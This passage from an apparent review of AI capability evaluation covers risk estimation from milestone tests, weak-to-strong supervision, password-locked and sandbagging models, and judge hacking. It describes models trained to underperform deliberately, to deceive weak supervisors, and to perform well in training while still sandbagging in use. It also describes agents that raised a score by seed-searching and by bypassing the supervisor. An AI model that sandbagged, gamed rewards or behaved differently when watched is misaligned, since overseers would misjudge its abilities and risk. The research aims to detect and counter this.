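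Suppose a task has ten steps, and at every step all of the model's continuations would work. The expert accepts the first one each time. The model would always have succeeded alone, but the method counts one bit, or a factor of 1/2, for each step and estimates its chance of success at 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues show that no fixed conversion from bits to success rates can correct this error. An evaluator can keep adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task. Each one adds a bit but hardly changes the true success rate. Eventually the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so the same number of bits corresponds to two very different success rates. In their experiments, the method's estimates were too low on every task.

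A factor can also be too high. Suppose only one of 16 continuations makes progress, but it ranks first. The method then applies a factor of 1/2, although the model acting alone would have made progress about one time in 16. So the result is not a reliable lower limit either.

Importance sampling is the correct way to estimate the probability of a rare event from a process that makes it more common. The evaluator weights each sampled text by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the process that produced it. Suppose a model produces a dangerous command once in 1,000 attempts, and an altered version produces it half the time. Each occurrence then counts for 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. Half of the altered version's samples contain the command, so the estimate averages 1 in 1,000, the original model's rate. When an expert steers the model, the evaluator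 can't calculate this weight because nobody knows q, the probability that this expert would have steered the model to this text.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, replace the expert with a copy of the model whose weights they have adjusted to make the event more common. Both p and q are then easy to calculate, because language models assign a probability to every text they produce. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, they report that the method needed, on average, over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling. They tested it only on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, for which they could obtain reliable reference values. Like the milestone method, it can also miss routes to the event. If the altered copy rarely takes a route that the original model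 does take, most sets of samples will miss that route and the estimate will usually be too low.

### What a record of failures can certify

Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities often see no successes, and want to know how much this should reassure them. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study what an evaluator can conclude if a model fails every test of every step but will get many attempts once it is in use. The answer depends heavily on what the model loses when an attempt fails.

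Let p be the success rate at each of k milestones, and let B be the number of attempts, where one try at one milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. There are about B places where such a streak could begin, so

risk with full reset ≈ B × pᵏ

If the model keeps every milestone it has passed, any k successes among the B attempts will do, however many failures lie between them. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose them, so

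risk with progress kept ≈ (Bp)ᵏ / k!

Both approximations hold only when the risk is small, and the second also requires Bp to be small. With four milestones, a step rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the risk is about 1 in 10 billion with full reset and about 4 in a million with progress kept. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk and multiplies the second by 16.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to results from the DeepMind evaluation. On a task called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every one of the four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single complete trial, but gave no guarantee for a series of attempts.

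Forty failures do not prove that the step success rates are zero. If each rate were 8.8%, forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so at 97.5% confidence the evaluator has to allow for rates that high. Unequal rates are also possible, but for the same chance of forty failures, equal rates give the largest product. At 8.8%, four successes in a row have a probability of about 0.00006. A streak of four can begin at B − 3 places within B attempts, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. This bound slightly overstates the risk, and a computer-assisted proof shows that the risk stays below 1% up to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failed attempt, the same forty failures are enough to keep the bound below 1% for only 10 attempts.

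More tests help far more when failures set the model back. For four milestones, the table gives the largest number of attempts for which a record without successes shows that the risk is at most 1%, again at 97.5% confidence. The full-reset column uses the simpler bound.

| Failures at each milestone | Attempts certified with full reset | Attempts certified with progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
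| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Certifying a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed tests if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept. Many real tasks fall between these extremes. An intruder who trips an alarm, for example, may lose access to a network but keep the passwords already copied. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues treat such cases as chains of segments, in which a failure sends the model back to the start of its current segment. An evaluator therefore needs to know what progress survives a failure in order to interpret the number of failed tests.

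### The transport assumption and hidden causes

The certificates also depend on conditions that the tests don't check. As in the milestone formula, the model must not skip milestones or find another route. The success rates measured from prepared states must also be at least as high as the model's success rates from the states it reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and require it to hold after every possible history, including everything the model remembers and every earlier success or failure.

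A prepared state that is too easy or too hard causes errors in an estimate, but only one that is too hard is dangerous for a certificate. If the evaluator's tidy files make a step easier than it would be in use, the certificate overstates the risk. The real risk may exceed the certified limit if the model would have done better with its own notes, or if it learns from its failures and does better on its hundredth attempt at a step than on its first.

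Measured step success rates can be right on average and still give the wrong risk for the whole task. Suppose a model refuses to cooperate in 90% of campaigns (a campaign is one series of attempts at the task) and completes every step it tries in the other 10%. Each step test is a fresh campaign, so the evaluator measures a success rate of 10% at every step. For a task with two milestones and two attempts, the calculation gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The true risk is 10%, because a model that completes the first step is certain to complete the second in the same campaign. This example adds refusal to a counterexample by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, in which an unspecified hidden cause determines whether all the attempts in a campaign succeed or all of them fail. A persistent fault in the test software or a model that deliberately underperforms could have the same effect.

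Forty failed step tests provide much less reassurance in this situation. If the hidden cause permits success in 8.8% of campaigns, forty fresh tests will all fail 2.5% of the time, just as before. But the chance of completing four milestones in four attempts is now 8.8%, rather than the 0.006% found by multiplying the step rates. Splitting the task into steps gains the evaluator nothing, since forty failed runs of the whole task would have supported the same 8.8% limit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note a similar result in reliability engineering, where testing the components of a backup system separately may be no better than testing the whole system if the components can fail together.

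An evaluator can look for a hidden cause by letting the model continue after it passes a step. If it then passes the next step far more often than when it starts that step from a fresh prepared state, multiplying the success rates of the steps gives too low an estimate for the whole task. This check needs at least one success to continue from, so it can't be used when every recorded attempt failed.

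## Experiments that train a strong model with a weaker supervisor

Experiments on weak supervision are easier to interpret than a record of failures, because experimenters know the answers to the tasks they choose and can train a fresh copy of the model for each comparison. Burns and colleagues started this line of work with a family of models built like GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task, they trained a smaller model on correct labels for half the questions, then trained a larger model on the smaller one's labels for the other half.

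### Language, chess and human preferences

The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model read the moves of a game and had to write the best next move. In the third, the model predicted which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred. A model trained to do this is called a reward model, and developers use its predictions as the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

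The share of the gap that the students recovered (PGR) differed greatly between the tasks.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | A chain of supervisors of increasing size |
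| Human preferences | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the dialogues |

The poor result on preferences is the most worrying, because this task is the closest to how developers use human judgements. Burns and colleagues took it as evidence that ordinary human feedback will probably work badly on models that surpass people. They also found that a student with a low PGR could often do better with the same supervisor.

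On the language tasks, they changed what the student was trying to match. In plain training, the target for each yes-or-no question is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes". The auxiliary confidence loss mixes in the student's own answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student's answer rounds to "yes", and α is 0.75, the highest value in the experiments. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's "yes" instead of pushing it toward the supervisor's "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made smaller students slightly worse, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

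The method also uses some information that did not come from the supervisor, namely that the experimenters had balanced the datasets. It adjusts the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch count as "yes". Burns and colleagues report that this adjustment made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

For chess, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used a chain of models in which each supervised a slightly larger one. This improved the final student, especially when that student was very large. In early trials, the same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting which replies people prefer. For the preference task, the paper first trained the student on the text of the dialogues without revealing which replies people had preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though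 the ceiling model received the same extra training.

### Weakening the supervisor

Some of these experiments train fresh copies of the strong model with weaker and weaker supervisors, which is the closest they come to gradually withdrawing help. Comparing the copies shows how much the result depends on the quality of the training labels. It cannot show whether a model will need support in use, because none of the copies had any support at run time.

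On language tasks, PGR fell as the supervisor became smaller but stayed above 0.2. On chess, it fell almost to zero, and with the smallest supervisors, making the student larger hardly improved its accuracy. Since the ceiling kept rising with the size of the student, the gap widened and larger students recovered a smaller share of it.

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, varied supervisor quality more finely in image recognition by retraining the final layer of AlexNet, an old image classifier, for different lengths of time. The student was a much stronger vision model with a ceiling of 74%. PGR was high when the supervisor was close to that ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened.

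A lower PGR need not mean a lower score, as the science questions of Lang and colleagues showed, but here it does. The student's score is

(1 − PGR) × supervisor's score + PGR × ceiling

so if the ceiling is fixed and both the supervisor's score and the PGR fall, the student's score must fall too. To take invented figures, with a supervisor at 60% and a PGR of 0.6 the student would score 68%, and with a supervisor at 40% and a PGR of 0.3 it would score 50%.

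A strong model with no supervisor does not necessarily score worse than one trained by a weak supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues complained that the OpenAI experiment lacked a comparison with the strong model before training, but an appendix by Burns and colleagues contains one for chess. The models had read many chess games in their general training, so they could already suggest moves, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also gave the models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of training them. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, so much of the ability must have been easy to bring out.

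### A limit of the student or of the supervision?

When only the supervisor changes, the strong model starts with the same ability at every point on the curve, so differences in initial ability cannot explain a fall in its score. The strong model could still lack part of the skill and have to learn it from the labels, so that worse labels would make it perform worse. The confidence loss is evidence against this explanation for the language tasks. It raised PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the same strong model and supervisor, so the strong model was capable of most of what it had failed to show under plain training.

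The kind of mistake in the labels matters as well as the number. Burns and colleagues started with correct labels and changed some until the error rate matched a weak model's. In one set they changed labels at random, and in another they changed the labels of the longest questions. PGR varied widely between such sets, although the labels were equally accurate. In a simpler experiment, the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on it. When random mistakes replaced them at the same error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. A curve of PGR against the supervisor's accuracy therefore omits a factor that can greatly change the result.

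An extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to every question, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The strong model had the same abilities as before, but the training no longer encouraged their use.

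This result supports one of Burns and colleagues' main caveats. Language models learn from human writing, so a very capable one may easily imitate human mistakes. The students in the main experiments had not learned to imitate small language models in this way, and the larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The experiments may therefore give too optimistic a picture of what will happen when people are the weak supervisors.

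Their other caveat is that the general training text already contains human supervision. They partly addressed this by using image models that had learned from pictures without category labels. AlexNet supervised the students and itself scored 56.6%. The stronger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model picked up without seeing the task, though recognising objects in photographs is a task humans can also do.

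The student's answers can also understate what it has learned. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity rather than its answers. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original strong model and 78% on a copy that had been trained on weak labels. The 78% was noticeably better than the copy's own answers and not far below the 82% reached by fine-tuning on correct labels. So training on flawed labels made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity, although the model still gave some wrong answers and the probe needed correct labels to find the right ones.

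In these cases, the supervision or the way the student trained on it limited the student's performance. The cause is still unclear for chess with the smallest supervisors, where the chain of models improved the student but did not bring it to the ceiling. The student might already have the missing ability, which better training on the same labels would bring out, or it might be able to gain that ability only from correct labels.

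### Repeating the experiment on open models

Others could not train OpenAI's models, but the basic result has held up on models that anyone can download. The research group EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to supervise a Llama 3 model with eight billion, on 25 language datasets taken mostly from the original experiment. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, leaving no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on the other 21.

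EleutherAI then tried several ways to improve on plain training, but none helped consistently. It had the student relabel its own training questions and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. It also dropped the examples whose labels looked most doubtful based on the strong model's internal activity, and tested several losses. The confidence loss beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the jump from 0.25 to nearly 0.8, because Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect between models of roughly these sizes.

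The group suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That is possible, but the failure of a handful of methods is weak evidence for it. Someone who had tried only these methods on GPT-4 might have suggested the same thing and missed the effect of the confidence loss.

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained one student on eight subjects at once, including mathematics, planning and reasoning about time. The student did about as well as separate students that had each trained on one subject. Replacing the mathematics labels with worse ones from a smaller supervisor, or leaving them out, hardly changed the student's results on the other subjects. A good average score may therefore hide a subject in which the supervisor was poor, so evaluators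 need to test each subject.

These results are also a practical case of the transfer test. If mathematics labels had brought out a general habit of careful reasoning, removing them should have lowered performance in the other subjects. There was little sign of this, but the other subjects' own labels may have been enough to bring out the same habit.

With the smallest supervisor, plain training gave a PGR of about 0.3. Zhou and colleagues raised it to about 0.5 by training another model, on examples where the supervisor and student agreed, to pick out the more trustworthy weak labels. They then trained the student on all the weak labels and afterwards on the selected ones. They also trained a second copy of the student on the first student's labels. It got fewer answers right than the first, although those labels were more accurate than the supervisor's. They blame the student's overconfidence,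 which makes its labels less varied with each round. The chain of chess models had less of this problem, perhaps because each new model was larger than the one before and could correct some of its mistakes.

### When the available labels miss the hard cases

A developer who has labels only for easy cases can train a model on those and hope it also improves on hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. An evaluator without answers to the hard puzzles would have seen only the improvement.

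Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. One version looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives consistent answers to a claim and its denial, on the theory that truth is consistent in this way. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of both kinds under conditions that developers are likely to meet. They did not test weak-to-strong training, but they point out that it relies on similar confidence losses.

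Some of their datasets contained a feature that stood out more than truth. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning, even though the prompt was clearly about truth. Other datasets were unbalanced. In one, the model had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced examples and often did worse with unbalanced ones. The last kind of dataset mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions, on which a model ought to be uncertain. The methods' predictions were often at least as confident for the opinions as for the mathematics, and one method classified every liberal opinion as correct.

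No method did reliably well on all three problems, not even the combinations that Canavan and colleagues designed to do so. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed. For example, a method may work on a standard mathematics test but fail to detect lawbreaking that people would miss, and nobody would have the answers needed to reveal the failure.

The confidence loss in its original form would also work poorly on unbalanced data. If one command sequence in a hundred is malicious, a rule that half of the answers must be "yes" would mark about fifty in every hundred as malicious. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of "yes" answers from the weak model's predictions in such cases, but this will not help much if the weak model misses most of the malicious sequences.

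### Learning to reason from poor rewards

Most of the students described so far chose between a few answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, instead studied models that write out their reasoning and learn by reinforcement. They weakened the supervision by giving a model as few as eight training problems, marking some of its answers against a wrong key, or rewarding it for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. The supervisor was a fixed answer key or the model's own votes, so there was no weaker model and no PGR to calculate.

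The results depended mainly on the model being trained. After training on eight mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had gained 32 points on a standard mathematics test by the time its training reward levelled off. A Llama model with twice as many parameters had gained 11. Llama reached nearly its highest reward after 55 training steps, against 170 for Qwen, so it learned the eight problems faster but learned less that it could apply to other problems. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains when up to 70% of the training problems were labelled with wrong answers, but Llama deteriorated at 50%. When the reward depended on matching the majority answer, only Qwen models with extra mathematical training made lasting gains. A more general Qwen model improved for a while and then collapsed because it learned to give the same answer every time, which guarantees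 a match.

To look for an explanation, Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether the models' written reasoning supported their final answers. Many of the Llama model's correct mathematical answers came after steps that did not support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Its attempts were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the problem.

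They then trained the original version of the Llama model on about 52 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. After this preparation, the same weak supervision produced large gains in all three settings. When the problems came with final solutions instead of the reasoning, the model still learned little from eight problems or from majority votes. So the student model itself limited the gains here, at least until it had the right preparation.

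The improved Llama had strong supervision at an earlier stage, because Rahman and colleagues kept only worked examples that ended in the correct answer. Counting it as a success for weak supervision alone would be misleading. Before reinforcement learning, they also removed every problem that a model failed in all 16 attempts or solved in all 16. The model could therefore already solve each remaining problem some of the time, which fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They conclude that earlier training largely decides the outcome. An evaluator who reports that a model learned to reason from eight examples should also report what it was trained on beforehand.

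### Making PGR the target

Burns and colleagues checked their students' answers against the correct ones many times while developing their methods. To avoid fitting the methods to the test, they held back their largest model and about half of the language datasets until the end. Wen, Qiu and colleagues went much further in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by having a group of AI agents try to raise PGR.

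Researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, the task of finding better ways to train a Qwen model with four billion parameters under a supervisor an eighth of its size. The agents had no access to the training or test answers, but each could submit predictions as often as it liked to a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which chat replies people preferred, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work.

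Part of this improvement carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data and tried it on a far larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, and they do not regard the result as a basic limit.

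The agents also raised PGR in ways that did not involve learning from a weak supervisor. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. In coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs against tests and used the results. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries. The PGR formula would not have excluded them, because it uses only three scores and does not account for how the student obtained its score.

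Some agents tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine chance events in training, and kept the best result. Suppose a method has a true PGR of 0.5 and chance moves each run up or down by about 0.1. The best of 20 runs will then average about 0.69, even though the method is no better. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

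Even a little information about the correct answers can raise PGR. When Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop training on the language tasks, PGR was 0.1 higher than when they used the weak labels. They called this cheating and did not count it as a method. A server that returns a score after every submission repeatedly gives out the same kind of information. A high PGR reached through a long search is therefore convincing only if the method also works on tasks, and preferably on models, that were not used in the search. By that standard, the agents' best method did well on mathematics and moderately well on coding, but none of their methods has yet been shown to work on a large model.

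### When nobody knows the ceiling

For a task beyond human ability, developers would have to set the ceiling with the best labels they could get. Suppose again that the student scores 75 and its supervisor scores 60. If a copy of the model trained on those labels scores 85, but would have scored 95 with correct labels, the developers will calculate a PGR of 0.6 instead of 0.43. They would also think the student was 10 points short of what the model could do, when it was 20 points short. Underestimating the model in this way could lead someone to judge it safe when it is dangerous.

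The developers would also need correct answers to mark the test, though random mistakes in the answer key have little effect on PGR. If the questions are yes-or-no and a random 10% of the key is wrong, true scores of 60, 75 and 95 will be measured as about 58, 70 and 86. The gaps between the scores all shrink in the same proportion, so PGR is still 0.43.

Mistakes in the key are far more harmful when the supervisor shares them, which is likely if people with the same blind spots provide both. Suppose the supervisor makes the same mistake as the key on that 10% of the questions, while the student and the ceiling model get them all right. The supervisor's score rises from 60 to 70, the student's falls from 75 to 65, and the ceiling falls from 95 to 85. PGR is now −0.33. The student appears worse than its supervisor because its correct answers to those questions are marked wrong.

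Developers can still measure how often the student and supervisor disagree, but disagreement guarantees that the student outperforms its supervisor only under the assumptions behind the misfit inequality. EleutherAI concludes that someone has to check the student against answers more reliable than ordinary human judgement. A small set of questions that experts had worked on for a long time might be enough, since checking a student takes fewer answers than training one. But the set would contain only questions the experts could eventually answer, and a student that does well on those may still copy its supervisor's mistakes on the rest.

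## Experiments on models whose hidden ability is known

Experimenters need to know what a model can do before they can tell how much of its ability a training method has brought out. They can arrange this by measuring a model's score and then training it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to restore the original score without the password. The password gives no help with the task, so the score with it shows that the model still has the ability, and any shortfall without it is a failure of the method. Experimenters can also use such models to check tests for whether training elicits an ability or creates it, such as training on very few examples.

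### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes abilities a model exhibits from abilities it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary.

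The researchers locked models with about seven billion parameters by training them to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a program and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

On tasks with long written answers, training repeatedly on one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. A locked model trained on reference explanations of faulty programs still scored well below its level with the password. It came close to that level when the demonstrations came from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate, so the ability was intact and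 the reference explanations had failed to bring it out.

These results support the idea that rapid improvement from a few examples is a sign of elicitation. Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored ability in the others, and in a model password-locked on both programming and mathematics, training on either one restored both. This generally worked even when each subject had its own password, though the results varied between exam subjects.

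Poor demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, were much less effective. The locked models trained on them did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. An evaluator who does this may be measuring the quality of the demonstrations and underrating the model.

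They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding only correct answers. This restored most of the performance on programs and explanations. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that there was rarely a correct solution to reward.

### When the evaluator does not know which models are locked

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that every model had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the problem more realistic by splitting researchers into two teams. The first team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests, and the second had to identify those two. The second team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

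Training was nevertheless very effective at restoring performance. Training on one correct demonstration from a test removed the underperformance on that test, although for one of the two models the researchers confirmed this only after the game. But training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. One such model gained ten percentage points on graduate science questions, and the team wrongly took this as a sign of sandbagging. A large improvement after one example therefore shows that the original score was too low, but it doesn't show the reason for the low score.

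Training can also improve a model's score by more than its hidden ability accounts for. On a set of hacking challenges, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35, so most of the gain from training did not come from unlocking the hidden ability. On noughts and crosses, a demonstration of one winning game raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always replied in the same way and the models could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

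Transfer between tests was an even less reliable sign of hidden ability. One sandbagging model underperformed on many tests and improved on most of them after training on a single one. The other underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training on other tests did not improve its score there. An honest model gained ten points on a reasoning test after training on a single programming example, as much as it gained from training on the reasoning test itself. An evaluator relying on transfer would have wrongly concluded that the honest model had been hiding an ability and that the second sandbagging model lacked hacking ability.

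### Recovering an ability with a weak supervisor

The demonstrations in both studies mostly came from capable models or known answers, which developers won't have for tasks beyond their own ability. Emil Ryd and colleagues tested what happens when the supervisor is much weaker than the model that is holding back, in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). The Decoder describes the experiment in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

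One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers to problems in olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. It did so in up to 90% of cases. A second team tried to recover the model's real performance using ten examples with verified answers and help from either GPT-4o-mini (the "weak" supervisor) or Llama 3.1 8B (the "very weak" one). The first team knew exactly how the second would train the model and could prepare it for that training.

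The second team tried fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers, reinforcement learning with the supervisor as judge, and the two in sequence. The table gives the figures The Decoder reported for the share of the model's true performance that each method recovered.

| Training method | Supervision | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 40% on mathematics |
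| Fine-tuning | Ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning | A weaker model as judge | Almost no gain on mathematics in nearly all runs |
| Reinforcement learning | Ten verified answers | Failed |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | A weaker model, even Llama 3.1 8B | 88–99% |

These percentages are not comparable with PGR, which counts only the part of a student's score above the supervisor's own.

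Fine-tuning on ten verified answers was nearly as good as the full sequence, so a developer who can obtain even a few reliable answers should use them. The full sequence is useful for tasks where nobody can obtain them. Llama's answers to olympiad problems were poor demonstrations, but fine-tuning on them disrupted the model's habit of answering wrongly. The model then began to give correct answers, which reinforcement learning could reward. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that a little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often made later reinforcement learning faster.

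Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning also worked on a model that had learned to deceive the supervisor. The fine-tuning weakened its ability to deceive enough for reinforcement learning to recover its real performance.

### Why reinforcement learning alone rewarded convincing mistakes

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model tries, and the judge decides which of those to strengthen. A judge who cannot solve an olympiad problem has to rely on whether a solution looks right. If the model almost never tries a correct solution, the judge mostly compares wrong solutions and rewards the most convincing one.

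An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, 30% are wrong but convincing, and 69% are obviously wrong. The judge approves these three kinds of answer 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. Li and Liu's formula for reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R/β). If R is the judge's approval rate and β is 0.2, training raises the share of correct answers from 1% to only about 5%, while the share of convincing mistakes rises from 30% to about 86%. The judge's average approval rate rises from 39% to 75%.

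If fine-tuning first raises the share of correct answers to 30%, with another 30% convincing but wrong, the same training with the same judge then brings correct answers to about 61%. The judge is no better than before, but there are now enough correct answers for its slight preference for them to have an effect.

In the first case, the judge's 75% is useless as a measure of the model, because only 5% of the answers are correct. The 5% is also a poor measure of the model's hidden ability, so an evaluator who had an answer key but didn't know about the sandbagging would underrate the model.

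This can also happen when a model is not holding back. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The rewards kept rising after the model's accuracy had started to fall, and the judge became worse at telling the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Developers with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but they would not need the judge because they could train with the key instead.

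Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model to argue against its own solutions, so that the judge read a critique before deciding. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. They had to limit the length of the critiques because in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

A judge can be easy to fool even if it is larger than the model it judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics under a range of judges, most of them larger than the model in training. With a judge six times its size, the smaller model's approval rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a poorer judge, approval reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. A fairly good judge accepted one answer in which every step was correct until the model added 5,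 8 and 28 and got 31. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less. With only 12 combinations of judge and model, Wang could not cleanly separate this effect from that of the gap between the two.

Making the judge solve the problem before it sees the answer can greatly reduce how many wrong answers it accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts, with little room to reason, until it approved 94% of its answers to school mathematics problems, although only about 20% were correct. The model still accepted 72% of wrong answers when asked to recompute the answer while checking, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. However, a supervisor who cannot solve the problem would also reject most correct answers under this rule, so the rule offers little help with the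 tasks that make weak supervision necessary.

### Recovery that does not last into use

Ryd and colleagues' results of 88–99% came from models that could not tell training from use. The abstract, as published by the research programme MATS, calls this condition critical, because a model that can tell the two apart may perform well in training and still sandbag in use. Training mostly changes behaviour that earns a low reward, so if the model already does its best in training, there is little to correct, and its behaviour elsewhere may stay the same.

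The researchers gave the model information that distinguished training from use. With the very weak supervisor, the share of true performance recovered then fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science, according to The Decoder. In some runs, fine-tuning reduced the sandbagging, but subsequent reinforcement learning partly restored it because the model learned to answer correctly in training while remaining able to sandbag in use.

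A model that can solve problems unaided may do well on them during supervised training, then succeed less often when the supervisor is removed. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily take this for dependence on the supervisor. A withdrawal test measures the drop but doesn't distinguish a model that cannot do the work alone from one that can but does not.

The failure matters little to someone who only needs to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, since success in training without hints already shows that it could. A firm that plans to rely on the model's work needs it to perform well in use, which success in training does not guarantee. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) draws this distinction in general terms, between construct validity (whether a test measures the intended property) and ecological validity (whether the test setting is close enough to real use).

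*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for whether models recognise evaluations, warns that such recognition can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate the property they are measuring. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

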